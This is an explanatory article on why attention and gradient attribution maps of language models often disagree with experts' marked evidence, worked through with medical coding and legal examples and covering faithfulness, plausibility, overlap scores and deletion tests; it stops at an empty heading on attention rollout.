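# Why Attention and Gradient Explanations of Language Models Often Disagree With Experts

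## What attention maps and gradient maps are, and what experts compare them with

Attention maps and gradient maps explain a language model's output by scoring each piece of the input text for its influence on that output. The scores are usually shown as highlighted words, which often differ from the words experts mark as acceptable reasons for the same output. Medical coding, which assigns standard diagnosis and procedure codes to a patient's record, is a good place to study the difference because coders already have to find the supporting passage when they review a suggested code.

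Suppose a hospital note reads "The patient was admitted with severe hypertension. ACE inhibitors were administered." A model assigns it I10, the code for primary hypertension in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). A coder would mark "hypertension" as the reason for the code, and passages that experts mark this way are called expert evidence. A map of the model's output might instead highlight "ACE" and the last full stop. ACE inhibitors lower blood pressure, so "ACE" is related to the diagnosis, but the full stop is not. The note is shortened from an example in *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025). Trained coding models do highlight drug names, and the paper reports explanations with "ACE" next to "hypertension" and "acyclovir" next to "shingles".

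In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) compared such maps with the evidence professional coders marked in 61 discharge summaries, the reports a hospital writes when a patient leaves. With a standard coding model, about 36% of what the attention map highlighted lay inside the coders' marks. The figure was about 31% for two common gradient maps and under 1% for random scores. The maps therefore do far better than chance, but most of what they highlight is text the coders did not mark.

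### From the note to a score

The model first splits the note into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Common words tend to stay whole, while rare or oddly written ones tend to be split. The models that Beckh and colleagues examined split "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", in capitals, into nine tokens (HYP, ER, BI, LI, R, UB, IN, EM, IA). A map scores each token separately, so it can highlight just part of a word, such as the "pirin" in "aspirin".

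Each token then becomes an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that the model learned during training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In that original version, an embedding has 512 numbers, and the model adds a signal for the token's position in the text. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, partly from the vectors at other positions, so after a few layers the vector at "hypertension" can also carry information from "severe" and "admitted".

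A coding model finally turns these vectors into one output score per code, a number between 0 and 1. Beckh and colleagues count a code as predicted when its score reaches 0.5. A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each input token a score for its influence on one output. A note therefore has a separate map for each code, and a token that contributes heavily to the score for I10, the hypertension code, may contribute nothing to the score for a smoking code. Below, x stands for the embeddings of the whole note, xᵢ for the embedding of token i, and f(x) for the output score of the code in question.

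### The attention map

Attention is the step by which one position in the network draws on others. The model computes three kinds of vector: queries, keys and values. A query represents the position that is collecting information. Each token offers a key, which the model compares with the query, and a value, which is the content it passes on. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole step as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

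where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. Division by √d keeps these numbers from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax then turns each row into positive shares that add up to 1. For a single query q, the attention weight on token i is

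aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

and the result of the step is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. An attention weight is therefore the share of one token's value vector in one such sum. If the scaled dot products for "hypertension", "ACE" and the full stop were 2, 1 and 0, and the note had no other tokens, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A transformer computes many of these weights. The encoder in the original design has six layers, each with eight attention heads. Each head is a separate copy of the calculation with its own learned queries, keys and values. For a note of 2,000 tokens, every head produces a table of four million weights, so anyone who draws an attention map has to choose among the weights or combine them.

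Coding models offer a natural choice of attention map. In the model that Edin and colleagues used, the encoder produces one vector per token, and a final attention step combines these vectors separately for each code. The query in that step is a vector the model has learned for the code, so I10 has a single row of weights, one per token, and this row is the attention map. (Their version omits the division by √d.) Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, describe three well-known coding models that use the same design with different encoders. To turn weights into highlights, Li, Schlegel and colleagues keep a fixed number or percentage of the tokens with the highest weights. Edin and colleagues instead use the threshold that agreed best with coders on a separate set of notes.

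Attention maps are appealing because they require no extra computation, since the model computes the weights anyway. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and according to Edin and colleagues, most studies of explainable medical coding used attention weights without comparing them with any other method. But a weight in the last step may reveal little about the original word, because by then each vector also contains information from its neighbours.

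### Gradient maps

A gradient map starts from the output score and asks how it would move if the input moved a little. The gradient ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ is the derivative of the score with respect to the embedding of token i. It has as many entries as the embedding, so a further step has to reduce it to one number, and a common choice is the length of the vector, written ‖ ‖. The plain gradient map is then

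sᵢ = ‖∂f(x)/∂xᵢ‖

A high value means that a small change in the embedding of this token would change the score for I10 a good deal.

Gradient times input also takes the embedding itself into account. Edin and colleagues compute it as

sᵢ = ‖xᵢ ⊙ ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ‖

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A toy function shows what this changes. Let f = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2. The gradients are 3 and 0.5, so the plain map ranks x₁ first. Multiplied by the inputs they become 0.3 and 1.0, and x₂ comes out ahead. The plain gradient measures sensitivity, whereas the product comes closer to measuring how much each input contributed to the value that f actually has.

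Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed, replaces the gradient at one point with gradients along a whole path. The path begins at a baseline x′, an input that stands for "no information", and runs in a straight line to the real input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The index i runs over the individual numbers in the embeddings. The model receives the baseline at α = 0, the note at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. In practice, a program averages the gradients at a limited number of points on the line. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest embeddings of zeros as the baseline. Another option is a row of mask tokens, which are placeholders for hidden words.

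The attributions from integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(x′). If the score for I10 is 0.90 on the note and 0.05 on the baseline, the method distributes 0.85 over the input. In the toy function with a baseline of zero, it returns 0.3 and 1.0, the same as gradient times input, because the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere on the path. The two methods differ only when the function is nonlinear, as a neural network is. Whether token scores add up to the same total depends on how the attributions for single numbers are combined. Summing them within each token preserves the total, while taking the length of the vector, as Edin and colleagues do, loses both the total and the sign.

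Attention maps and gradient maps measure different quantities. An attention map shows an intermediate result from one step of the computation, while a gradient map shows how the final score changes with the embeddings through all the steps. The two need not agree mathematically, and Edin and colleagues found that they frequently differed on which tokens mattered most.

### Faithful to the model, plausible to the expert

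*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two criteria for judging explanations such as these maps, which earlier work had often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

The hypertension note shows how a map can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse. Suppose a model assigns I10 whenever a blood pressure drug appears and ignores the word "hypertension". A map that highlights "hypertension" would be plausible, because it satisfies the coder, but unfaithful, because it misdescribes the model. A faithful map would highlight "ACE inhibitors", and a coder who wants the diagnosis in writing would reject it as implausible. The coder sees only a note with some coloured words, so he or she can't tell that the rejected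 map is the accurate one.

The plausible but unfaithful map is the more dangerous of the two because it hides the defect. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with its explanation and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. They also argue that having people judge an explanation, or comparing it with marks people have made, can only measure its plausibility. If people could tell by looking whether a map was faithful, they would already understand the model and would not need the map.

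An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the computation. Because any summary of a large network loses something, Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect perfect faithfulness and instead ask for degrees of faithfulness to be measured for a given model, task or kind of input.

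The distinction has since spread beyond language research. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a framework by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration for AI in medical imaging, scores plausibility and fidelity (its word for faithfulness) separately, alongside consistency and usefulness. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) treats every explanation as a quantity taken from the model plus the meaning a person gives it. On this view, an attention weight of 0.67 on "hypertension" is a fact about the model. Only the interpretation, that the model assigned the code I10 because of that word, can be unfaithful.

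### Where a mismatch can come from

In the earlier example, the map highlights "ACE" where the coder marked "hypertension". The map may be inaccurate. The model's score for I10 may depend almost entirely on "hypertension", even though the explanation method highlighted "ACE". The model would then be sound, and only the map would need fixing.

Another possible explanation is that the map is right and the model uses different evidence from the expert, in which case a better map would only show the mismatch more clearly. ACE inhibitors and the code for hypertension probably often occurred together in the model's training records, so the drug name helps to predict the code. Beckh and colleagues point out that a coder would object because doctors prescribe the same drug for different conditions, and a drug given after the diagnosis doesn't justify the diagnosis.

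Maps can also disagree with experts because the expert evidence is incomplete or open to dispute. Most of the studies discussed so far compare maps with MDACE, a set of hospital records in which professional coders marked the text behind each code. One team of coders marked only enough text to justify a code, while another marked everything that supported it. If a note mentions hypertension four times and the coder marked only the first mention, a map that highlights the third counts as wrong. Some marks would not justify the code on their own. Beckh and colleagues found that, for a history of smoking, a coder had marked "in the distant past" but not the smoking. They also reviewed the cases where a model's highlights and the coders' marks shared no tokens, and judged that the words still matched in meaning in about half of them. That share is rough because two authors with basic medical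 knowledge made the judgement from the highlighted words alone.

Experts can differ about what counts as evidence. Li and colleagues built a second dataset, RD-IV-10, in which medical professionals marked indirect mentions and medications as well as the diagnosis itself. It has about 2.4 marked passages per code, compared with about 1.2 in MDACE, and its passages are more than twice as long. Under those guidelines, "ACE inhibitors" could well be correct evidence for I10, although the same highlight would be an error in MDACE.

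Scores on single words may also be too crude to express the expert's reason. A coder who reads "smoked for seven years in the distant past" relies on the combination of "smoked" and "past", but a map could give both words high scores without showing the relation between them. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that individual token scores cannot capture such interactions, where two pieces of text jointly influence a prediction.

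The mismatch alone does not show which of these causes produced it, because in every case the observer sees only a highlight on "ACE" and an expert mark on "hypertension". Several causes can also operate at once and cancel out. An inaccurate map of a badly trained model may highlight exactly the word the expert chose, so agreement does not prove that the map is accurate or that the model is well trained. To separate the causes, one has to intervene on the model, for instance by deleting "ACE inhibitors" from the note and seeing whether the score for I10 falls, and check the expert evidence independently.

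### Encoder classifiers and generative models

Most of the evidence comes from encoder classifiers, but most people who use a language model today use a generative one. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods, groups language models by architecture. Encoder-only models such as BERT and RoBERTa read the whole text in both directions and suit tasks like classification. Decoder-only models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 produce text one token at a time, predicting each from the tokens before it. A third group, which includes T5, combines an encoder with a decoder. The coding model of Edin and colleagues has a RoBERTa encoder and 131 million parameters, which is tiny compared with current generative systems.

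The design changes what a map can show. In an encoder, the vector at "hypertension" can include information from "ACE inhibitors" in the following sentence. A decoder prevents this by setting the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. A classifier has one score for I10, and the map explains that score. A generative model writes the code as one or more tokens, perhaps in the middle of a sentence, each with its own probability and so its own map. Whoever makes the maps has to decide which tokens to explain and how to combine their maps. Sun reports that researchers have recently adapted the main attribution methods to decoder-only models and to outputs of several tokens, but a result measured on a coding classifier does not necessarily apply to a generative model.

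Users can also ask a generative model for an explanation directly. Li and colleagues prompted several such models to copy the passages of a note that support a given code. The passages matched the expert evidence well, although some did not appear word for word in the note and the researchers had to align them with the original text. These passages are further output from the model, even though they may look just like highlights from an attention map. Nothing in the procedure ties them to the computation that would have produced the code, so their agreement with a coder measures plausibility.

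## How agreement with the expert and with the model is scored

Plausibility scores compare the words a map highlights with the words an expert marked. Faithfulness scores measure how much deleting words from the text changes the model's output. Most published scores for attention and gradient maps come from one of these two procedures, and both have weaknesses that can change which map looks better.

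### Overlap with the expert evidence

Suppose the expert marks 4 tokens in a note, the map highlights 5, and 2 tokens are in both sets. Precision is the share of highlighted tokens that the expert also marked, 2/5 = 0.40. Recall is the share of the expert's tokens that the map found, 2/4 = 0.50. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44

The same number comes from doubling the shared tokens and dividing by the combined size of the two sets, here 4/9.

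Token counts ignore whether the highlights form a readable phrase, so researchers also score whole passages. *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the coding dataset of that name, counts an exact match only when the map highlights the same run of tokens as the coder. "Peptic" gets no credit if the coder marked "peptic ulcer disease". In *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) consider this too harsh, since one extra token rarely changes the meaning. They divide the number of tokens two passages share by the number in at least one of them, and accept a match above 0.5. If the 4 and 5 tokens in the example were single passages, the ratio would be 2/7, or 0.29, and they would not match.

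Cheng and colleagues also compare the highlighted strings regardless of position, so "hypertension" at the end of a note matches "hypertension" at the beginning, but "hr" for "hour" also wrongly matches "hr" for "heart rate". The choice of measure matters a good deal, as one attention map had an F1 of 25% on exact passages, 36% on tokens and 48% on tokens regardless of position.

A coder may only need the map to point to the right part of the page. Beckh and colleagues therefore define a proximate match, in which every marked passage contains at least one highlighted token and any stray highlights lie within ten tokens of a marked passage. All these measures require a cut-off that turns scores into highlights. DeYoung and colleagues avoid choosing one by measuring the area under the precision-recall curve across all cut-offs.

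### Missing marks and the number of highlights

Medical coders normally stop once they have enough evidence for a code, and Cheng and colleagues report that they skip equally good evidence later in the note to save time. In the earlier example, a note mentions hypertension four times but only one mention is marked. A map that highlights all four has a recall of 1.0 but a precision of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.40 even though every highlighted word is right. Matching the highlighted words by string instead of by position would give the map full credit.

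Keeping only the first highlight of each word would fix this if coders marked the first mention. Beckh and colleagues expected to find such marks near the top of documents, but in discharge summaries, the team that stopped at sufficient evidence placed its marks mostly at the beginning and the end.

As a different remedy for medical images, Lago and colleagues suggest scoring a map against several levels of expert evidence. For a mammogram, one level would be the lesion the radiologist outlined, and another would be the surrounding tissue that radiologists look at, as recorded by an eye tracker. For text, the levels might separate the diagnosis from supporting details such as medication.

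The number of highlighted tokens also limits the score. If the map highlights k tokens and the expert marks n, the best attainable F1 is

2 × min(k, n) / (k + n)

For selections of 5 and 4 tokens, the highest possible F1 is 0.89. If a map always highlights the top 1% of tokens, it selects 20 in a 2,000-token note. If the coder marked only 2, F1 cannexceed 0.18, even when the map includes both. DeYoung and colleagues, who need a fixed number of tokens for their deletion tests, use the average length of the human evidence in each dataset. This matches the human evidence length on average, but it can be too long or too short for a particular text.

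### How far experts agree with each other

Every overlap score treats the expert evidence as the answer key, so it matters whether a second expert would have produced the same key. Studies usually report this as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and can handle several labels on one passage.

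In Cheng and colleagues' project, pairs of professional coders first marked the same three charts independently. Alpha was 0.53 for the pair who marked sufficient evidence and 0.24 for the pair who tried to mark everything. Some of the disagreement was trivial, such as marking the same finding in different places, and one coder lacked experience. The coders then reviewed each other's marks, a supervisor settled the remaining disagreements, and alpha rose to 0.97 and 0.96. These later figures measure agreement after discussion, so they don't show that another coder working alone would reach the same answer.

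Li and colleagues had a second medically trained annotator mark some of the codes in 13 discharge summaries. When the two annotators' marks were compared in the same way as a map's and an expert's, the F1 was 53% on tokens and 32% on passages. The second annotator had marked 80% of the first one's tokens, but the first had marked only 44% of the second's, so much of their disagreement was over how much text to mark. A map with a token F1 of 50% on these notes would agree with an expert almost as well as the two annotators agreed with each other. A model could exceed the annotators' score, because one trained on a single person's marks could learn that person's habits.

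Experts may not agree on which codes to assign. For *RuCCoD* (2025), a dataset of Russian health records, medical professionals assigned ICD codes and kept those that at least two of them had chosen. These made up 50% of the codes proposed. *RuCCoD* also cites earlier studies with kappas between 0.27 and 0.42. An expert who would not have assigned a code is unlikely to mark the same evidence for it as one who would have.

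In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human rights law to predict the outcomes of 40 cases at the European Court of Human Rights and highlight the facts behind each prediction. Agreement between the specialists was low, with kappa averaging 0.24 and ranging from −0.03 to 0.56 across 76 pairings of a case with an article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to missing legal context. For instance, the specialists did not know which complaint was the main one, and the task named Article 6, on fair trials, without saying which of its several parts was at issue. Some of the disagreement also arises because the convention's wording is deliberately abstract and allows more than one sound argument for the same outcome.

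Agreement is much higher on everyday material. For film reviews, fact checks and similar tasks, DeYoung and colleagues report kappas from 0.62 to 0.85, although some of these compare each annotator with a majority vote that includes that annotator's own vote. They also hired doctors to mark evidence in reports of clinical trials. They expected high agreement because the doctors were experts, but did not collect a second set of marks. The results from medicine and law suggest they were too optimistic, although those experts had longer texts and finer marks than most of the everyday annotators. A study that reports a map's F1 against one expert should therefore also report the F1 between two experts on the same texts, since otherwise a low score could be due to either a poor map or inconsistent marks.

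### Deleting words to test the map

Tests of faithfulness use the model as the reference. If a map has found the tokens that drive the output, removing them should lower the output, and keeping only those tokens should leave it nearly unchanged. With r for the highlighted tokens and x∖r for the text without them, DeYoung and colleagues define

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r)

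Suppose the score for a code is 0.90 on the full note, 0.30 without the highlighted tokens and 0.80 with those tokens alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 (0.90 − 0.30) and sufficiency is 0.10 (0.90 − 0.80). Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. Sufficiency is negative when the score is higher with the highlighted tokens alone than on the full note.

These numbers depend on what the model does with no text at all. If it already gives the code 0.85 on a blank page, almost any highlights will look sufficient. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, therefore divide by the drop from the full text to an empty one, and reverse sufficiency so that higher is better. When neither drop is negative, their formulas reduce to

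normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / (f(x) − f(∅))

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / (f(x) − f(∅))

where ∅ is the empty text. If the model gives 0.10 on the empty text in the example, the two scores become 0.75 and 0.88.

Length is a further complication. A map that highlights the entire note has a perfect sufficiency of 0, and its comprehensiveness equals the full drop to an empty text, yet it explains nothing. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) deals with this by removing tokens one at a time in the order of their scores and averaging the drops:

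AOPC = (1/N) × Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x without the first i tokens)]

where i runs from 1 to N, the number of tokens. Removing the highest-scored tokens first gives a comprehensiveness score, and removing the lowest-scored first gives a sufficiency score. DeYoung and colleagues instead remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, to make the scores comparable across datasets whose texts differ greatly in length. They also report the result for tokens in random order, which shows how much of a score any map would get.

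### Texts unlike anything in the training data

Deleting "hypertension" and "ACE" from the note in the first section leaves "The patient was admitted with severe. inhibitors were administered." The model's training records contained few sentences like that. Its score for I10 might fall because the evidence is gone or because the text is strange, and the deletion test does not show which. Sufficiency tests alter the text even more, since they can reduce a 2,000-token note to two or three words. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) replaced the unwanted tokens with masks instead of removing them and obtained similar sufficiency scores.

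The concern here is how unfamiliar the text is to the model. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normalized AOPC* that a text can look like nonsense to a person without being a problem, because faithfulness concerns only the model.

One way around the problem is to remove the highlighted tokens from the training texts as well, train a new model on the edited texts, and measure how far its accuracy falls. The new model was trained on texts with gaps, but it is not the model that the map was meant to explain.

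Namazov and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation, and the results conflicted. They compared two methods of choosing highlights. MaRC searches for a short set of tokens that is both sufficient and comprehensive, while ISR tries several kinds of map on each case and keeps the highlights whose removal changes the output most. MaRC scored higher than ISR on normalised sufficiency (0.61 against 0.28) and comprehensiveness (0.78 against 0.62). After retraining, ISR did better than MaRC, and a plain attention map did better than both, even though it had scored about the same as random highlights in the deletion tests (0.26 and 0.42).

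MaRC's lead on the deletion scores is unsurprising, because it optimises nearly the same quantities. Edin and colleagues mention the more general objection that a deletion test is itself a way of deciding which tokens matter, so a high score may only mean that the explanation method resembles the test.

A legal expert then read the highlights for ten of the cases. In seven, the expert judged that MaRC's highlights neither supported the finding of a violation nor were enough to reach it. The same was true of ISR's highlights in nine. Many highlights were fragments such as "stated that, based". The proportions are rough because they come from one expert and ten cases, but the expert mostly rejected the highlights from the method with the best deletion scores.

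### Comparing scores between models

Researchers often use AOPC to argue that one model is easier to explain faithfully than another. Edin and colleagues show with two tiny models why this doesn't work. Each takes four inputs, all equal to 1, and adds them up with fixed weights:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

The weights are the true contributions, so a map that reports them is perfectly faithful for both models. Removing the inputs of f₁ from the largest down lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Sufficiency is also worse for f₁, at 0.50 against 0.35. f₁ scores worse only because it spreads its reliance over more inputs. Dividing by the drop to an empty text would not remove the gap, because the output of both models falls from 1 to 0.

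The way a model combines its inputs has a similar effect. A coding model may need only one of two mentions of hypertension, so deleting the first changes nothing. Another may need both "smoked" and "past", so deleting either removes the whole effect. In Edin and colleagues' toy version, comprehensiveness scores can range from 0.325 to 0.60 for a model that needs either input and from 0.65 to 0.925 for one that needs both. The worst explanation of the second model therefore scores higher than the best explanation of the first.

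Real language models differ just as much. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest attainable AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the tokens could produce:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

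Both perfect explanations above then get a comprehensiveness score of 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every possible order, which is feasible only for texts of about a dozen words. An approximate search took around ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens on a powerful graphics processor. The number of model runs grows with the square of the text's length, so a hospital note of 2,000 tokens would need about fifteen times as many.

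Normalisation changed the ranking of the models but hardly changed which explanation method scored best for any one model. On the longer reviews, the rank correlation between the unnormalised and normalised sufficiency scores was 0.47 across models and 0.97 across methods. Unnormalised scores are therefore still reasonable for comparing how faithful an attention map and a gradient map are to a given model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared unnormalised scores between models, and the conclusions drawn from those comparisons need checking.

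### What sufficiency measures

Kamp and colleagues found that models generally did worse on the texts with the lowest sufficiency scores, where the human-marked words alone nearly reproduce the model's output, than on the texts with the highest. This counts against reading a low score as a sign that the marked words are informative, because models should then do better on those texts. The study used four models of 110 to 160 million parameters and six datasets. The tenth of texts with the highest scores had more correct predictions than the tenth with the lowest, by as much as 62 percentage points for one BERT model and 75 for one GPT-Neo model. For ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, the difference was close to zero or slightly reversed.

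Part of the pattern may come from how sufficiency is calculated. Kamp and colleagues track the probability of the correct label, and sufficiency starts from that probability on the full text, which is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong. They read the score as describing how the rest of the text raises or lowers that probability, and rename it "contextual impact". That reading holds either way. In one film review, the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone produced a higher probability of a positive label than the whole sentence did, because the surrounding words lowered it.

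The same can happen in a hospital note. If the score for I10 is 0.90 on both the full text and "hypertension" alone, sufficiency is 0. The rest of the note may be irrelevant, or it may mention a blood pressure drug that raises the score and a normal reading that lowers it by the same amount.

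## Why attention weights can point to the wrong words

In the deletion tests on human rights cases, a plain attention map did about as well as random highlights. An attention weight is one number from the middle of a long computation, and the steps before and after it determine whether it carries any information about the word it is assigned to.

### The vector behind the weight

An attention map shows the weights but not the value vectors they multiply. Suppose the final attention step for I10, the hypertension code, gives a full stop a weight of 0.9 and "hypertension" a weight of 0.1. If their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5, the full stop adds a vector of length 0.09 and "hypertension" adds one of length 0.50, more than five times as long despite its smaller weight.

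Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this product instead of the weight. They write the output of an attention head at position i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ uⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the weight on token j, and uⱼ is the token's value vector after the matrix that carries the head's result back into the main network. Their norm-based analysis scores each token by the length ‖aᵢⱼ uⱼ‖.

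They applied it to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In a typical head, the lengths of the vectors varied by about 22% around their average, but in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The corrections were largest for tokens with little meaning. For the marker that separates two passages, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so higher weights tended to go with shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also gave frequent words shorter vectors without giving them smaller weights, so a map of the weights overstates the contribution of words like "the".

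In a translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues paired each English word with the German word that had the highest weight, or the greatest weighted length, and compared the pairs with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so the choice of layer mattered far more than the choice between weights and lengths.

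*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) points out that people could read attention weights the way they already do if a model scaled all its value vectors to the same length. This scaling would not correct for differences in direction, though, and later layers respond to only some directions.

### What the output layer does with the vector

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a text classifier small enough to write out in full. It has one attention layer followed by a linear layer. With a single head, its output score is

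f(x) = Σₜ aₜ (w · vₜ)

where vₜ is the value vector of token t and w holds the weights of the linear layer. The contribution of a token is therefore aₜ (w · vₜ). Take w = (1, 0), a full stop with weight 0.9 and value vector (0, 5), and "hypertension" with weight 0.1 and value vector (0.5, 0). The full stop contributes 0 and "hypertension" 0.05. Norm-based analysis would also get this wrong, because the full stop's weighted vector has a length of 4.5.

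For the same model, Lopardo and colleagues derived the gradient with respect to the embedding eₜ of a token:

∂f/∂eₜ = aₜ W_vᵀ w + (aₜ/√d) (w · (vₜ − v̄)) W_kᵀ q

Here v̄ is the weighted average of the value vectors, q is the query, and W_v and W_k are the matrices that turn embeddings into values and keys. The first term is the effect of changing what the token passes on, and the second is the effect of changing how much attention it attracts. Both contain aₜ, which helps explain why attention and gradient maps partly agree in such a model. But both contain w too, so a token with a large attention weight can have a gradient that is close to zero or that lowers the score.

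They made the same comparison with LIME, a method that replaces random words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. On long texts, LIME's score for a word is about 1.5 times the difference between the word's contribution aₜ (w · vₜ) and the placeholder's, so it comes close to measuring the contribution itself if the placeholder is chosen sensibly.

In one film review, the attention maps ranked "popular" highest, but none of the other methods did. All of them treated "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as lowering the score. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient methods and LIME give more useful explanations than attention weights. Their formulas support this for a single layer without residual connections (links that add a layer's input to its output), but the researchers warn that the result may not hold for deeper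 networks.

### Weights without a sign

Softmax produces only positive numbers, so an attention map cannot show whether a word raises or lowers the score for an output. In "patient denies smoking", the word "denies" may lower the score for a smoking code, but the map would still highlight it in the same colour as "smoking".

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this leads to a false reading. Their test takes the token x* with the largest score e*, ignoring the sign, and removes it or blocks it from the model. The map fails if

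e* × [f(x) − f(x∖x*)] < 0

The scores in an attention map are all positive, so a failure means that the model became more confident without the highest-scoring token. The table gives the share of failures on restaurant and shop reviews, news articles and questions about images.

| Score used by the map | Reviews | News | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
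| Weight × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

The gradient here is the derivative of the output with respect to the attention weight. A map with randomly assigned signs would fail half the time, so 40% is a poor result. The scores in the last row are also all positive, yet they fail much less often than the weights alone, so part of the improvement must come from choosing a better token and not only from knowing the sign. Norm-based scores are always positive too, and in two of the models for image questions they failed about as often as the plain weights.

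Liu and colleagues found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores were similar for maps that passed the sign test and maps that failed it, probably because those measures remove many tokens at once and the error often concerns only the top one. The failure rates come mostly from older network designs and models that combine images with text, so they may differ for current language models. As in other deletion tests, the altered input may be unfamiliar to the model, so Liu and colleagues averaged the results of three ways of removing a token.

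### Positions that hold other words

Each attention weight applies to a position in the text, and the vector at that position holds more and more information from other words in later layers. In the hypertension example, attention to the last full stop may therefore be attention to information about the diagnosis stored there. The weight would then be correct for the position, but it would mislead a reader who took it to show that the full stop itself mattered.

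*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that language models store the sentiment of a passage at commas and full stops, which have no sentiment of their own. When ten irrelevant tokens followed the phrase expressing the opinion, the importance of the full stops relative to that phrase rose from 0.29 to 0.63. This suggests the effect could be stronger in long documents such as hospital notes.

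Models vary widely in how much they rely on this storage, so a highlighted full stop has to be interpreted differently in each one. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three generative models to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set the vectors at chosen positions to zero, one layer at a time. In the later layers of GPT-2, a small early model, accuracy stayed high when they kept only the vectors at full stops and question marks, and collapsed when they zeroed only those vectors. The punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, but in only one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and in none in Gemma.

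*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that removing commas, articles and other minor tokens lowered models' scores on a test of general knowledge and a test of long texts, even when the removed tokens were all irrelevant to the task. This fits the idea that models store information in such tokens, but scores may also have dropped because text without commas and articles is unusual input.

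Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how quickly the mixing weakens the link between attention weights and input words across layers. Their six-layer model predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the prediction changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the attention weights in the first layer had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with these changes. The correlation was 0.10 in the second layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. Above the third layer, the weights were almost uniform.

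### Attention rollout and its limits

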